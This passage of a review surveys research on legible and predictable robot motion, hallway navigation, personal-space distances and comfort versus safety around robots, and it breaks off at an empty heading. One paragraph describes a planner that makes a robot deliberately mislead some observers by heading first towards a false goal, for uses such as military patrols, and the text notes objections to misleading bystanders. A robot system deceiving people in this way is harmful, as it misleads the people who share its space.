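Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether people see the conflict between predictability and legibility that the model implies. They made videos of three characters reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The characters were a simulated dot, a two-armed robot named HERB, and a human. Each reached once along a path that scored higher on predictability and once along a path that scored higher on legibility. To remove other clues, the researchers kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both videos. They cropped out the human's head to hide the gaze, and they slowed the footage down.

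The study recruited 432 people online and divided them between two experiments. In the predictability experiment, participants drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their drawing. In the legibility experiment, participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored zero.

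On average, participants rated the predictable paths 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. The legible paths scored 6.75 for goal recognition and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. Both results support the theory, but the effects were small. In each experiment, the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

HERB was the exception on predictability. The path meant to be legible matched people's expectations at least as well as the path meant to be predictable. To find out why, the researchers asked five local people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the side, but because they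 thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. The fourth imagined it grasping the bottle from above, and the fifth imagined it pushing against the other object for support.

The model needs a cost function that describes what the observer expects, and each of these five people would have needed a different one. This seems a bigger problem than the small effects. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn each person's expectations from demonstrations, or that people could get used to the way a robot moves, although their early results on familiarity showed severe limits for less natural motion. Either approach might work for a factory worker who spends months beside the same arm, but a delivery robot passes hundreds of strangers a day and has to rely on one guess about what all of them expect.

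A follow-up experiment, first reported in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), tested how much exaggeration people can make sense of. The researchers showed the dot moving along seven paths, from the straight one to a very wide one, with cost limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Each of the 297 people who gave usable answers saw one path. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall on the widest paths, but it did not fall significantly.

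The measurements missed much of the confusion about the widest path because most people either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly arrived, so few answered during the strange part in between. The researchers therefore showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to name the goal. These people were more confident on the path with a limit of 40 than on either the straight path or the widest one. Those who saw the widest path were also much more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

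Sreedharan and colleagues produced a stronger version of this effect. They showed people a map of an office in which a robot might be fetching coffee or mail. The robot could not reverse, and on one map it went so far to the right that it could no longer reach the mail. Under the 2013 definition, this path is excellent evidence that the robot is fetching coffee, but 27 of the 30 people whose answers counted said it was fetching neither. On another map the robot took a more natural route, and 28 of 31 people correctly answered coffee. The researchers had encouraged doubt by mentioning that the robot might have other tasks and by adding a plant and a bin to the map. But real offices also contain other objects, and few people in them know every task a robot might have.

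### Explicability and transparency

Researchers who study the planning of whole tasks, such as a sequence of deliveries, use some of the same words differently. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines explicability as how close a plan comes to what an observer expects, given a known goal. That is nearly what Dragan and colleagues mean by predictability. The paper uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether the observer can tell how the rest of the plan will go. If a robot can reach a known goal by three equally short routes, all three are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one it will take.

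A sensible plan can also be inexplicable. In one of their examples, a robot with an arm that sticks out takes a longer route so that the arm won't hit a wall. The route is efficient under the robot's model of the task, but an observer who doesn't know about this constraint has a different model and sees a pointless detour.

The narrower sense of predictability matters most when people work together. Someone cooking with a robot may know that it is making a salad and still need to know which vegetable it will cut next. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018) introduces a measure of how well an observer can predict the rest of a plan after seeing its first few actions. If the observer has seen no actions, the measure reduces to ordinary predictability.

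Chakraborti and colleagues use "transparency" to mean legibility. Elsewhere the word has a much wider meaning and often refers to what a company discloses about its system, so a robot whose motion is perfectly legible may still not be transparent in that sense.

### Learning to move legibly

The 2013 method needs the lowest cost of getting from every position to every goal. This is easy to compute in open space but hard for an arm with many joints working among obstacles. Several recent methods avoid the calculation by using diffusion models trained on example paths. These models learn to turn random noise, step by step, into paths that resemble the examples.

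Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, generated many different curved paths and ranked them from −1, the most ambiguous, to 1, the most legible. They trained one diffusion model to produce a path at any requested rank, and another to turn that path into arm movements. An engineer can then raise legibility when people share the table and lower it when speed matters more. At the highest rank, in simulation, the system stayed about as far from the wrong goal as an earlier method designed only to maximize legibility, and it always reached the correct goal.

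To rank the paths, Shi and colleagues used a simple model of the observer that puts a bell curve around each goal and compares the heights of the curves at the robot's position. The model ignores speed, so a robot racing past a goal scores the same as one slowing down to stop there, though most people would interpret the two very differently. The ranking also treats its midpoint, 0, as the most predictable motion. This makes predictability a point on the legibility scale, whereas the 2013 account defines the two as separate properties.

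Exaggeration wastes time when the goal is already obvious. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues therefore built a system that moves legibly only in ambiguous scenes (*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, 2026). They trained an ordinary diffusion model on 200 demonstrations, froze it, and added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, the system draws an ellipse between the robot and its goal. If another possible goal falls inside the ellipse, the legible network steers the motion. Otherwise, the efficient one does.

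The researchers scored each method on keeping away from the wrong goal and on efficiency in a simulated navigation task with ambiguous scenes. On both scales, 0 and 1 roughly match the worst and best training examples. Their version of the earlier maximum-legibility method scored 0.85 for keeping away but only 0.02 for efficiency. The ordinary diffusion model scored 0.42 and 0.77, and the adaptive system fell between them, at 0.64 and 0.47. When the goal was obvious, the adaptive system was the most efficient of the three. It also ran on a real robot arm, with about five seconds of computing time.

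All three methods reached their goal in more than 98% of runs, so a test of task correctness would not have distinguished them. Yet they differ greatly in how clearly they signal where the robot is going. The clarity scores are proxy metrics too. They measure distances between a path and the wrong goal, and neither Shi's team nor Jacquet Crétides's showed the paths to people, which both name as future work. Given the experience with HERB, people may not agree with the scores.

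### Planning without learning

Some robots have to react to a person from one moment to the next, which rules out optimising a whole path in advance. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what they want and helps. The robot has no goal of its own to reveal, so its motion has to show which goal it has inferred. At each step, it scores a possible movement by comparing how likely a person would be to make it for the inferred goal and for the most easily confused alternative:

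score = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | closest rival)

A score of zero means the movement fits both goals equally well, and a negative score means it looks more like a movement towards the rival goal. The robot multiplies this score by a chosen weight, adds it to a measure of progress towards the goal, and makes the movement with the highest total. The person can then tell early whether the robot has guessed their goal correctly, and can let go of the joystick if it has or correct it if it hasn't. Liu and colleagues tested their system with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm. Participants understood the robot's guesses better and steered less than with ordinary assistance. However, these participants were users, who knew what they wanted and had good reason to watch the arm closely.

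For tasks made up of separate actions, engineers can use existing planning software. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström use a standard planner to generate up to 200 different plans that all reach the true goal. For each plan and each candidate goal, they divide the cost of the best plan for that goal by the cost of the best plan for it that includes the actions an observer would have seen so far. A ratio near 1 means the actions make good sense for that goal. An exponential formula turns the ratios into probabilities, much as in the 2013 model, and the program picks the plan with the best legibility after a penalty for length.

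The benefit varies widely with the task. In a parcel logistics problem without the penalty, the chosen plans scored about three times higher for legibility than the shortest plans but were also about three times as long. With a small penalty, legibility rose by 43% and length by 17%, which seems a much better trade-off. In a block-stacking problem without the penalty, plans grew to six times the shortest length. In an intrusion-detection problem, legibility did not improve when the observer saw every action.

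Persiani and Hellström also separate the robot's knowledge from the observer's. In their example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that are missing from the commander's map, so it must work out how its route will look to someone who believes the floor is clear. The legible route crosses some of the obstacles, though this is less efficient, because going round them would suggest that the robot was heading for a different room. This addresses the problem of the protruding arm, provided that the robot is right about what the commander knows. Persiani and Hellström did not test this with people, but simulated less informed observers by randomly deleting up to 80% of the actions and details from the plans.

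### An observer who watches from the start

Most of these methods also assume that the observer sees the whole movement. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, point out that walls, furniture and limited fields of view usually prevent this. Their planner assigns each observer a visible region of the floor and counts only the part of the path inside it. This helps if the robot knows where people are standing and which way they are looking. People may also be looking at a phone, a problem that *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines.

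The legibility score puts the most weight on the start of the movement, which is a particular problem when people arrive late. In the worked example, the bend raises the probability of the right goal from 0.54 to 0.61 early on. Three-quarters of the way up, the probability is 0.76 on the bent path and 0.73 on the straight one, so a visitor who comes round the corner at that point gains almost nothing from the detour.

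## What legible motion does for people who share the space

In the experiments so far, most of the people who judged robot motion watched a video and only had to guess. Someone who works beside a robot has to act on her guess and loses time if it is wrong. For *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot to find out whether legible motion helps a person in that position.

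For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The participants were 18 to 61 years old, and only five had a technical background. Each did the task three times, once each with predictable motion, legible motion, and what the researchers call functional motion, which aims only to reach the goal without a collision. Functional planners work partly at random, so the researchers generated several paths and picked the one that revealed the least about the robot's goal, which made it harder to read than typical functional motion.

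The robot did its part of the job in all three conditions. When the cups stood close together, participants worked out the robot's goal 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion, and took by far the longest with functional motion. Much of this advantage was gone by the time the order was finished. Legible motion shortened the total time for 15 of the 18 people, but the average difference from predictable motion was not statistically significant. Video recordings showed that some people who had guessed early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure.

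Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall. On the questionnaires, they rated functional motion below the other two on every scale, including trust and comfort. Legible motion tended to score a little higher than predictable motion, but the difference wasn't significant, and the two scored the same on feeling safe. Even functional motion frightened few people. Most kept working while the arm swung about, and their main complaint was that they couldn't coordinate with it. One called out "Wait for me!" and another said that the robot had "tricked me". The researchers suspect that the laboratory setting made people trust the robot too much.

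Participants also tended to say that legible motion was closer to what they had expected, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Some called it "direct" or "efficient", though it was less efficient than the predictable motion. Dragan and colleagues then showed both motions to 16 other people online, who did not have to guess the goal and chose the predictable one about 70% of the time. It seems that when a motion makes people's work easier, they come to believe they would have expected it.

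### Meeting a robot in a hallway

Participants in the tea study needed to know the robot's goal. A nurse who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, but usually not where it is going. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this difference in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*.

They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long out of room dividers. Participants played factory inspectors, walking back and forth to put stickers on an easel at each end, while a slim wheeled robot always came the other way. Each of 45 people did this with five controllers, the programs that steer the robot:

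- The *no legibility* controller only makes progress and avoids collisions.
- The *destination* controller also tries to show which end of the hallway the robot is heading for.
- The *fixed side* controller shows whether the robot will pass on the left or the right. The researchers chose the side at random in advance, and the robot kept to it.
- The *adaptive side* controller predicts which side the person will take, chooses the other one, and changes its choice if the person does.
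- *Social momentum* treats the person and the robot as two bodies turning around each other. The direction of turn gives the passing side, and the controller strengthens whichever side is already emerging.

After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The researchers later used the recorded paths to find the moment from which the participant and robot were on course to pass with at least 0.8 metres between their centres. They measured how early each encounter was settled by how long this moment came before the closest approach. They also estimated how much of the avoiding the robot did.

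| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

At the participants' usual walking speed, a person and the robot approached each other at about 1.4 metres per second. They had typically settled the encounter with about 2.3 metres left to cover between them when the robot used social momentum, and about 12 centimetres when it used the destination controller.

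The destination controller did badly because it had nothing useful to show. A robot driving straight down the middle already makes it obvious which end it is heading for, so the controller rewarded the robot for staying in the middle, where it was most likely to block the person. Participants complained that the robot "took the same path I was moving". The destination controller also made them change speed more abruptly than any of the three controllers that showed a side did.

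The fixed-side robot produced smoother walking than the robot with no legibility, but people rated the two equally competent. Only the two controllers that responded to the person scored significantly higher on competence. One participant said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". The adaptive-side robot caused significantly less discomfort than the fixed-side and destination robots, but none of the legible controllers differed significantly in discomfort from the robot with no legibility.

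Goyal and colleagues also asked participants whether they could tell quickly and accurately "where the robot wants to go". This was the study's most direct question about legibility, and the answers did not differ significantly between controllers. The wording may partly explain this, because in a hallway with two ends everyone knew where the robot was going. Even so, the study has no direct evidence that people understood the legible robots better. The time at which an encounter was settled doesn't provide it, because a robot that moves aside early improves that measure even if the person has understood nothing. The researchers accept that clear signalling and courtesy are hard to separate here.

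Keeping to the customary side does not seem to explain why the legible robots did well. The two parties passed on that side in 69% of all encounters. The destination and no-legibility robots followed the custom most often, in 81% and 76% of encounters, but were the slowest to settle who went where. The fixed-side robot followed it only about half the time and was much faster to settle this.

### People who are not paying attention

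In the second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three of the robots: social momentum, adaptive side and no legibility. The researchers compared these distracted walkers with the undistracted ones from the first study.

Distracted people did not rate any of the three robots significantly better than the others. But they walked more smoothly beside the social-momentum robot than beside the robot with no legibility. They also settled encounters with the social-momentum robot earlier, at 2.35 seconds before closest approach, compared with 1.78 seconds for the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 seconds for the robot with no legibility.

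Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their attention without forming an opinion of it. The robot may also have helped by moving aside, which clears the way even for someone who never looks up. But its share of the avoiding rose only from 20% with no legibility to 24% with social momentum, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A questionnaire alone would have missed the benefit.

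The participants averaged 22 years old in the first study and 24 in the second. The first group came from university mailing lists, and both groups said they were fairly familiar with robots. The robot moved at 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of their walking speed, and met one person at a time. A healthy student can dodge a robot that slow at the last moment, so these studies probably understate how much an early signal would matter to someone on crutches. They also can't show whether such a person would notice the signal or could use it.

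### Less effort, more time

A legible path is usually longer than the most direct one. The tea study could not measure how much extra time this takes, because the researchers made every motion last equally long. Liu and colleagues measured it with a system that helps people steer a robot arm. Fifteen people used a game controller to guide a real arm to one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. When the system's help was legible, their average effort, measured by how hard they pushed the stick, fell by 27%, but the task took 12% longer, up from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

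The 27% is an average for each moment of the task, which now took just over a second longer. Multiplying the two changes suggests that total steering fell by about 18%. That still seems worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring. Participants thought so too, and their rating of how well they had worked with the robot rose from 5.3 to 8.2 out of 10.

The effort fell because people could see that the robot had inferred their goal. In a simulated version with 20 participants, the researchers paused each run halfway and asked which of two goals the robot had inferred. With ordinary help, people answered correctly 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A moderate weight on legibility raised this to 96%, and doubling the weight raised it to 99%. The higher weight made the robot seem more intuitive but no easier to work with, and some participants found it too assertive.

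Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion might then reveal the mistake sooner, which is one of its main attractions. But their robot also takes more control when it is confident, so the user could end up fighting the arm as it moves towards the wrong box.

### Where the observer stands

The person steering an arm usually has a fixed seat and a good view. Other people see the same motion from elsewhere, and an exaggeration that is obvious from the front may be almost invisible from the side. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) projected the robot's path onto the flat image that a particular observer sees and calculated its legibility there. If the arm is reaching for the farther of two bottles, a sideways swing makes the goal clear to an observer above. To an observer at the side, the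 farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner raises the arm instead.

In online tests with a simulated arm, people named the correct goal 20% of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint and 44% when it took their viewpoint into account. Most answers were wrong even then, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that arm movement alone may not be enough to show the goal from some angles. They suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

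Exaggerating a robot's path to show where it is going is useful only where the observer can see it. A legible motion planner can therefore move the robot straight while an obstacle hides it and save the detour for the visible part of the path. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots, goes further by favoring paths that keep the robot within the observer's field of view.

A robot in a busy room has several observers, and motion that helps one may not help another. Yammanuru and colleagues calculated how legible different paths were to an observer who could see only part of the floor. The ordinary straight path scored 0.44. A path planned for someone who could see the whole floor scored 0.33, because it curved out of the observer's view. A path planned for what the observer could see scored 0.45, barely better than the straight path.

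Their planner can also be deliberately obscure to some observers. Each observer gets a number from −1 to 1, and for anyone below zero the robot either stays out of sight or first heads towards a false goal. Yammanuru and colleagues have military operations and patrols in mind, among other uses. The robot can be clear to friendly observers and misleading to unfriendly ones when the two groups watch different areas, but when they watch the same area, both see the same motion. In one such case, the score for the friendly observer fell from 0.43 on the straight path to 0.39, even though the unfriendly one counted for only a quarter as much. All the scores were calculated for observers who never move, and none were tested with people. In a public place, someone would have to decide which bystanders the robot should mislead, and those bystanders would have good reason to object.

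### When going straight works as well

Poor viewing angles may explain why exaggeration failed in some studies. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) showed 30 people videos of a simulated arm reaching for one of two objects and asked them to stop each video as soon as they knew which. A correct guess was scored as the fraction of the video watched and a wrong guess as 1, so lower scores were better. The average score was 0.53 with plain motion and 0.63 with exaggeration alone. The researchers point out that a flat screen gives little sense of depth, and that they had exaggerated in only one direction.

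The cues came from an earlier experiment in which 14 participants reached for bottles while an observer sat opposite, and tried to show by movement alone which bottle they wanted. They slowed down, opened their hand earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip, but rarely exaggerated. When the simulated arm moved more slowly and changed its grip, people's score improved to 0.46. Adding the other two cues, one of which was exaggeration, improved it further to 0.44, the best result. Exaggeration can therefore help when combined with other cues, even where it does harm by itself.

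Kebüde and colleagues also describe two earlier comparisons that did not favor exaggerated motion. In one, straight reaches showed the goal better than curved ones. In the other, Bodden and colleagues found that simple or straight motion could be as clear as legible motion, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

The number of objects also affects how legible a robot's motion is. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people watch real robot arms reach for objects on a table. One planner came from earlier research on legibility, and a new one steered the arm away from every object except its target. The two worked about equally well with five objects in a row, but the new planner was significantly clearer with 20 objects scattered about. A test with only the five objects would have missed this difference.

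### Predicting where people will go

The adaptive hallway robots worked partly by predicting which side a person would take, so more accurate predictions might help further. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Two participants at a time built block towers in a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between their tables. The robot kept the same controller but used five prediction methods, ranging from ignoring people to using a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians.

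People moved more smoothly when the robot predicted their positions more accurately, but they did not report more comfort or less workload, and they finished slightly fewer tasks in the same time. Stratton and colleagues measured accuracy as the average distance between a person's predicted and actual positions. Two predictions can be equally inaccurate by this measure but have very different consequences. For example, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may cross in front of her and block her way.

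The robot that ignored people visited the most tables, and people moved more smoothly around it than around any other robot. One person said it "seemed more predictable". But people also reported more discomfort with it than with the robot that used the neural network. Smooth walking therefore doesn't prove that people are comfortable, and the same caution applies to the hallway results.

One of the prediction methods assumed that people and robots contribute equally to avoiding each other. In this study, people did less of the avoiding than the robot, and in Michigan their movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. In the hallway study, people did more than three-quarters of the avoiding. The two studies calculated these figures differently, but the tasks also differed. A person walking down a hallway has little to do except get past the robot, whereas someone building a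 tower wants to reach the next block. Moving the robot quickly and directly also conflicted with people's own speed and comfort. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took a less direct route, and in Toulouse, discomfort was greater when the robot was faster and more direct.

### When legibility is worth the detour

The detour in a legible path can only help if people are unsure about something they need to know. In the first order of the tea study, the cups stood well apart, and legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion. The benefit also depends on how soon people need the information. In an exploratory analysis of the hallway studies, the advantage of social momentum over no legibility was larger among people who walked faster.

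People may predict a robot's next action better when it tells them in words than when it signals with movement. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed videos of a four-legged robot to 210 people online and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, roughly what random choice among the six answers would give. Leaning, crouching and other body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and written text to 88%. With body movements, people were slightly less confident than with no signal, even though they were right three times as often.

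These figures probably overstate how well speech and text work, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, because the videos had no crowd noise and the display was large and easy to read. The body movements also weren't generated by a legibility planner, so better-designed motion might work better. Unlike speech and text, motion doesn't depend on a shared language, and it doesn't need a screen. In a quiet ward, though, a short announcement in the local language may well be clearer than a detour, and it doesn't lengthen the trip.

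Finally, the robot needs room to choose a side, as it had in the experimental hallway. An emergency department aisle lined with trolleys may have only one way through, and a robot will block it even if it signals clearly that it is coming. The robot would help more by waiting at the end of the aisle until the nurse has come out.

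## Comfort, perceived safety and actual safety

A robot that waits at the end of an aisle can't run into a nurse while she squeezes past trolleys. She may not believe that, and even if she does, she may dislike having it there. Actual safety depends on how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. Perceived safety is a person's belief that the robot will not harm them. Comfort is how at ease they feel near it, which they can report or researchers can infer from their behaviour or bodily responses.

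Comfort, perceived safety and actual safety can vary independently. For *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots* (2006), Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt asked ten people to walk down a corridor while a robot came towards them. The robot had collision-avoidance software and moved at 0.6 metres per second, about half of walking pace, so the actual risk was low. Two people were scared anyway, because they "did not know what to expect from the robot". Others walked fast and close to it, apparently without fear, but still disliked the wide, slow detour it made around them. One of them complained that it was "paying too much attention to him".

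A dangerous robot can also be reassuring. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot which looks soft can still hit hard if it moves fast or stores energy in its springy parts. Suppose a care home buys a padded robot with a friendly face and a heavy, badly controlled arm. A resident who leans in to pat it is comfortable and believes she is safe, although the arm could injure her.

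Engineers mostly work on actual safety, for instance by limiting how hard a factory robot may press on each part of a person's body. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, describes a robot arm that keeps a wider margin when its prediction of where a person's hand will go is less certain. This cut intrusions into the safety zone about tenfold, but the researchers did not measure how safe people felt.

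Questionnaires often don't separate comfort from perceived safety. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 volunteers rated encounters with a robot from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable), so someone who felt perfectly safe but annoyed had no obvious number to choose.

### Hall's zones

Most research on comfort around robots is about distance, and much of it starts from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who divided the space around a person into four zones in the 1960s:

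- The intimate zone, up to 0.45 metres, is for lovers and close family.
- The personal zone, from 0.45 to 1.2 metres, is for friends and for waiting in line.
- The social zone, from 1.2 to 3.6 metres, is for business contacts and other people who aren't friends.
- The public zone, beyond 3.6 metres, is for speeches and concerts.

*'Hey robot, please step back!'* (Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey, 2014) reports that Hall estimated these distances by eye, in arm lengths, and meant them for northern and western Europeans and white Americans. If people treated a robot as they treat a stranger, they would keep it at least 1.2 metres away, but in most experiments they let it come closer.

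Pacchierotti's team had the robot pass participants at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 metres. Participants rated the widest gap most comfortable, at 4.25 out of 5, although the five with a technical background slightly preferred 0.3 metres. The researchers took this as tentative support for their hypothesis that people want robots to stay out of the intimate zone. But all three distances lie inside that zone, so the study shows only that people preferred the largest gap tested.

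Lauckner and colleagues had 35 participants drive a prototype hospital transport robot towards themselves by remote control and stop it just before they felt uncomfortable. To find the limit at the side, participants moved as close to the passing robot as they could bear. The limits averaged about 0.77 metres in front and 0.46 metres at the side. People may let a robot come closer when they control it than when it drives itself.

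Results differ widely even with the same model of robot. Lauckner and colleagues compare two earlier studies of the PeopleBot, the machine Pacchierotti's team used. In one, about 40% of people let it approach to half a metre, where its safety limit stopped it. In the other, only about 10% used the robot within their intimate zone, and about 75% kept it in the personal zone. In *Come Closer* (2023), none of the distance ranges people kept from a robot fell within the social zone. People seem to keep robots at the distance Hall assigned to friends, but that doesn't mean they regard robots as friends.

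Pooling the studies doesn't settle the question. *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* (Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020) is a review and meta-analysis, meaning that it statistically combines the results of many experiments. Leichtmann and Nitsch had to get some of the information by email and estimate some from the figures and text of the original papers. Researchers also measure distance from different points. Pacchierotti's team measured from the middle of the person to the side of the robot, while others measure from the robot's centre. For a robot half a metre wide, this choice alone changes the result by 25 centimetres, more than half the depth of the intimate zone.

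Hall's zones are therefore poor design thresholds, though discomfort becomes common at roughly the innermost boundary. Jafari and colleagues found that comfort rose sharply at around half a metre and then levelled off. They also tested a rule that predicts comfort whenever the robot stays at least a metre away. People were comfortable in 76% of the encounters that met the rule, but also in 58% of those that broke it. A robot that always stayed at least a metre away would often move aside for people who didn't need it to, and people would still be uncomfortable in about a quarter of encounters.

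### What changes the distance

A humanoid robot can change its shape while approaching someone. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), a 1.18-metre-tall Booster T1 humanoid walked towards 41 seated participants at 0.4 metres per second. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance they found comfortable. The robot approached each participant with its arms in each of four positions, in both a narrow room and a wide one.

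| Arm position | Forward reach | Average stopping distance | Distance at which 80% had not yet stopped it | Comfort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 cm | 62–66 cm | 88 cm | 4.1–4.2 |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68–76 cm | 118 cm | 3.3–3.8 |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76–79 cm | 126 cm | 3.4–3.5 |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm | 2.9–3.0 |

The distance that suits 80% of people moves from Hall's personal zone into the social zone when the same robot raises its arms. People may have been keeping the nearest part of the robot away from them without being frightened by the raised arms. Gao and colleagues measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, and the arms added 45 centimetres of reach but only 31 to 36 centimetres of stopping distance. The robot's hands therefore ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to the person than its chest had been with its arms down. People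 rated the outstretched arms as less comfortable, but the comfort score averages five questions, including ones about safety and intimidation, so it doesn't show which answers changed.

Comfort also depends on the direction of approach. *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots* (Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues, 2023) used videos filmed from the viewpoint of someone being approached. Viewers were more comfortable when approached from the side than from the front, and by a human than by a robot. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) studied a robot that only passes by. It found that comfort rose with distance, and that people liked the robot passing behind them less than in front of them.

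People are less comfortable around faster robots. In Jafari's study, they rated their comfort at an average of 4.04 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, and 3.56 when it moved at 2.8. The time left before a collision, if person and robot both kept the same speed and direction, was slightly more strongly linked to comfort than speed or distance, though all three links were moderate. The effect of height is less consistent. In earlier experiments, people let a cylindrical robot 35 centimetres high come closer than a 1.7-metre humanoid, but the two robots differed in much more than height. Between 1.2 and 1.4 metres, height made no significant difference.

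Some of the variation in comfortable distance comes from differences between people. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* (Takayama and Pantofaru, 2009) tested 30 people and found that those who had owned pets or worked with robots let a robot come closer. When the robot's head pointed at a person's face rather than their legs, women kept it farther away and men let it come closer. *Human-robot proxemics* (Mumm and Mutlu, 2011) found that a robot's gaze made people keep a greater distance only if they disliked the robot. A delivery robot has no information about whether the strangers it passes like it or have owned pets.

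A robot that leaves a wide gap can still feel unsafe if it moves aside too late. In *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a robot in a corridor, controlled by a hidden operator. People felt less safe when it swerved abruptly at 2 or 4 metres from them. At 6 metres they still found it uncomfortably close, and at 10 metres the move confused some of them. The researchers settled on 8 metres, which is more than the corridors in many experiments allow.

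### Reading the body and behaviour

Stopping distance can miss discomfort that other measures detect. In Gao's study, 36 of the 41 participants said the robot's closeness constrained them more in the narrow room. Participants' pupils also widened more there, but they did not stop the robot detectably farther away. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022), in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, found a similar pattern with 72 people and a factory robot. Smaller rooms had no significant direct effect on distance, but they made people feel more aroused and less in control, and people who felt that way kept the robot farther away.

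Researchers measure physical signs of stress partly because questionnaires interrupt the encounter and depend on memory. Under stress, people sweat slightly, which causes brief rises in the skin's electrical conductance, and the intervals between their heartbeats tend to vary less. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots*, Gupta, Shin and colleagues (2024) recorded both signals from 17 people who sat in an apartment while one or two robot dogs walked around. The signals indicated more stress with robots present than during a relaxing nature video, and more when the robots walked through the rooms than when they searched them. A comparison across the whole group suggested that two robots were more stressful than one, but comparing each person's skin response to two robots with their own response to one did not.

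The nature video is a weak comparison because almost anything walking through the room, including a person or a real dog, would probably be more arousing than a film of scenery. Gupta and colleagues also chose their measures partly by how well they separated the robot sessions from the video, which probably exaggerates the difference. A more serious problem is that skin conductance rises with excitement and curiosity as well as fear. It can show to the second when a person reacted, but researchers still have to ask the person why.

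Pupil size is just as hard to interpret. In Gao's wide room, people's pupils opened wider when the robot's arms were down than when they were straight out, although people rated arms down as the most comfortable position. Perhaps this happened because they let the robot come closer when its arms were down. A controller that treated wide pupils as a sign of distress would have chosen arms straight out, the less comfortable position.

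Behaviour has the advantage that a robot's own sensors can often detect it. A startle is hard to fake, and Pagliarani and colleagues note that a close, rapid approach can cause one involuntarily. But a startled person may be laughing a second later, and someone who dreads the robot may not startle if they see it coming. Stepping back and taking a detour are more deliberate, so they are more open to other explanations. In Pacchierotti's corridor study, one participant jumped suddenly to see how the robot would react, and three others moved left because they were imagining they had to reach an office on that side. Judged by their movements alone, all four could have been counted as uneasy.

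These measures are most useful together. If someone steps back, shows a spike in skin conductance and then says the robot scared them, there is little doubt that it did. When the measures disagree, averaging them would hide what may be the most informative result. For example, a worker might report no discomfort but take a detour through another corridor every day.

### Getting used to it

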